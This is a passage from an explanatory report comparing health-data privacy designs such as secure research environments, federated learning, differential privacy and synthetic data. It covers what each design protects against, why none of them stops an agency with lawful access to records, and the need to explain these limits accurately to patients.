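None of this shows that safer designs lead to fewer opt-outs or franker patients. Healthwatch Bedford Borough reported that few people at six workshops about a secure environment in the east of England said they would opt out, but nobody checked whether they later did. OpenSAFELY had already been running for a year when more than a million people opted out over the government's plan for a central GP database in 2021. They were reacting to a different system, and most had probably never heard of OpenSAFELY.

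Getting patients to disclose more would be even harder. A patient who never told her doctor about her suicidal thoughts may let researchers use her record because it says only "stress at work."

| Design | Threat it stops | Distortion it adds | Evidence on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure research environment, as in OpenSAFELY | Researchers browsing or copying records | No notes, letters or images | Approval from juries and most workshop participants, but no measured effect on opt-outs or candour |
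| Federated learning | A new central copy of the records | Little loss of accuracy, but developers can't inspect the data | None found |
| Differential privacy, central model | Someone learning about one person from a published result or model | Noise, which weighs most on small groups | Explanations had no detectable effect on willingness |
| Differential privacy, local model | Also hackers, insiders and court orders at the organisation collecting the data | Much more noise | Somewhat more willingness in surveys |
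| Synthetic data | Outside researchers seeing real records | Uneven loss of quality between groups when combined with differential privacy | None found |
| On-device processing | The company, or anyone with access to its systems, reading what users type | No training data unless phones send updates | Low ratings from chatbot users |

### When an agency already has the records

ICE got patients' addresses from the Medicaid database itself. It could still have received the same files if CMS had given researchers only synthetic records and trained every AI model with differential privacy. These designs protect against leaks and against copying by the people who use the data, but only legal limits on disclosure can restrict an agency with lawful access to the original records.

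The local model and on-device processing come closest to an exception, because the organisation never has the exact data. But a clinic can't treat a patient if the symptoms it receives have been randomly changed, and Medicaid can't pay for her care without knowing who she is. These designs can protect answers to a survey or conversations with an app, but not an ordinary medical record.

Federated learning avoids creating a new central database, which can make an agency's work harder because officers would have to approach each hospital separately. This helps little if a central database already exists for another reason, as it does for Medicaid.

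A secure environment also doesn't determine which data go into it, so it could hold health records linked to immigration status as securely as any others. DARE UK's *NHS England Engagement Series* describes public discussions of that kind of linkage, in which people always attached conditions to their support.

Governments can also change the rules around a design. The legal directions for OpenSAFELY's wider service expire on 31 March 2027 unless the health secretary sets another date, according to NHS England's *NHS OpenSAFELY Data Analytics Service Pilot Directions 2025* (2025).

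Hospitals that describe these designs to frightened patients therefore need to be precise. "Researchers can't see your record" may be true, but a patient could easily take it to mean that immigration officers can't either. Smart and colleagues hope that someone who particularly fears the police would refuse to share data under the central model. An accurate explanation could lead such people to share less, which would be the right decision for some of them.
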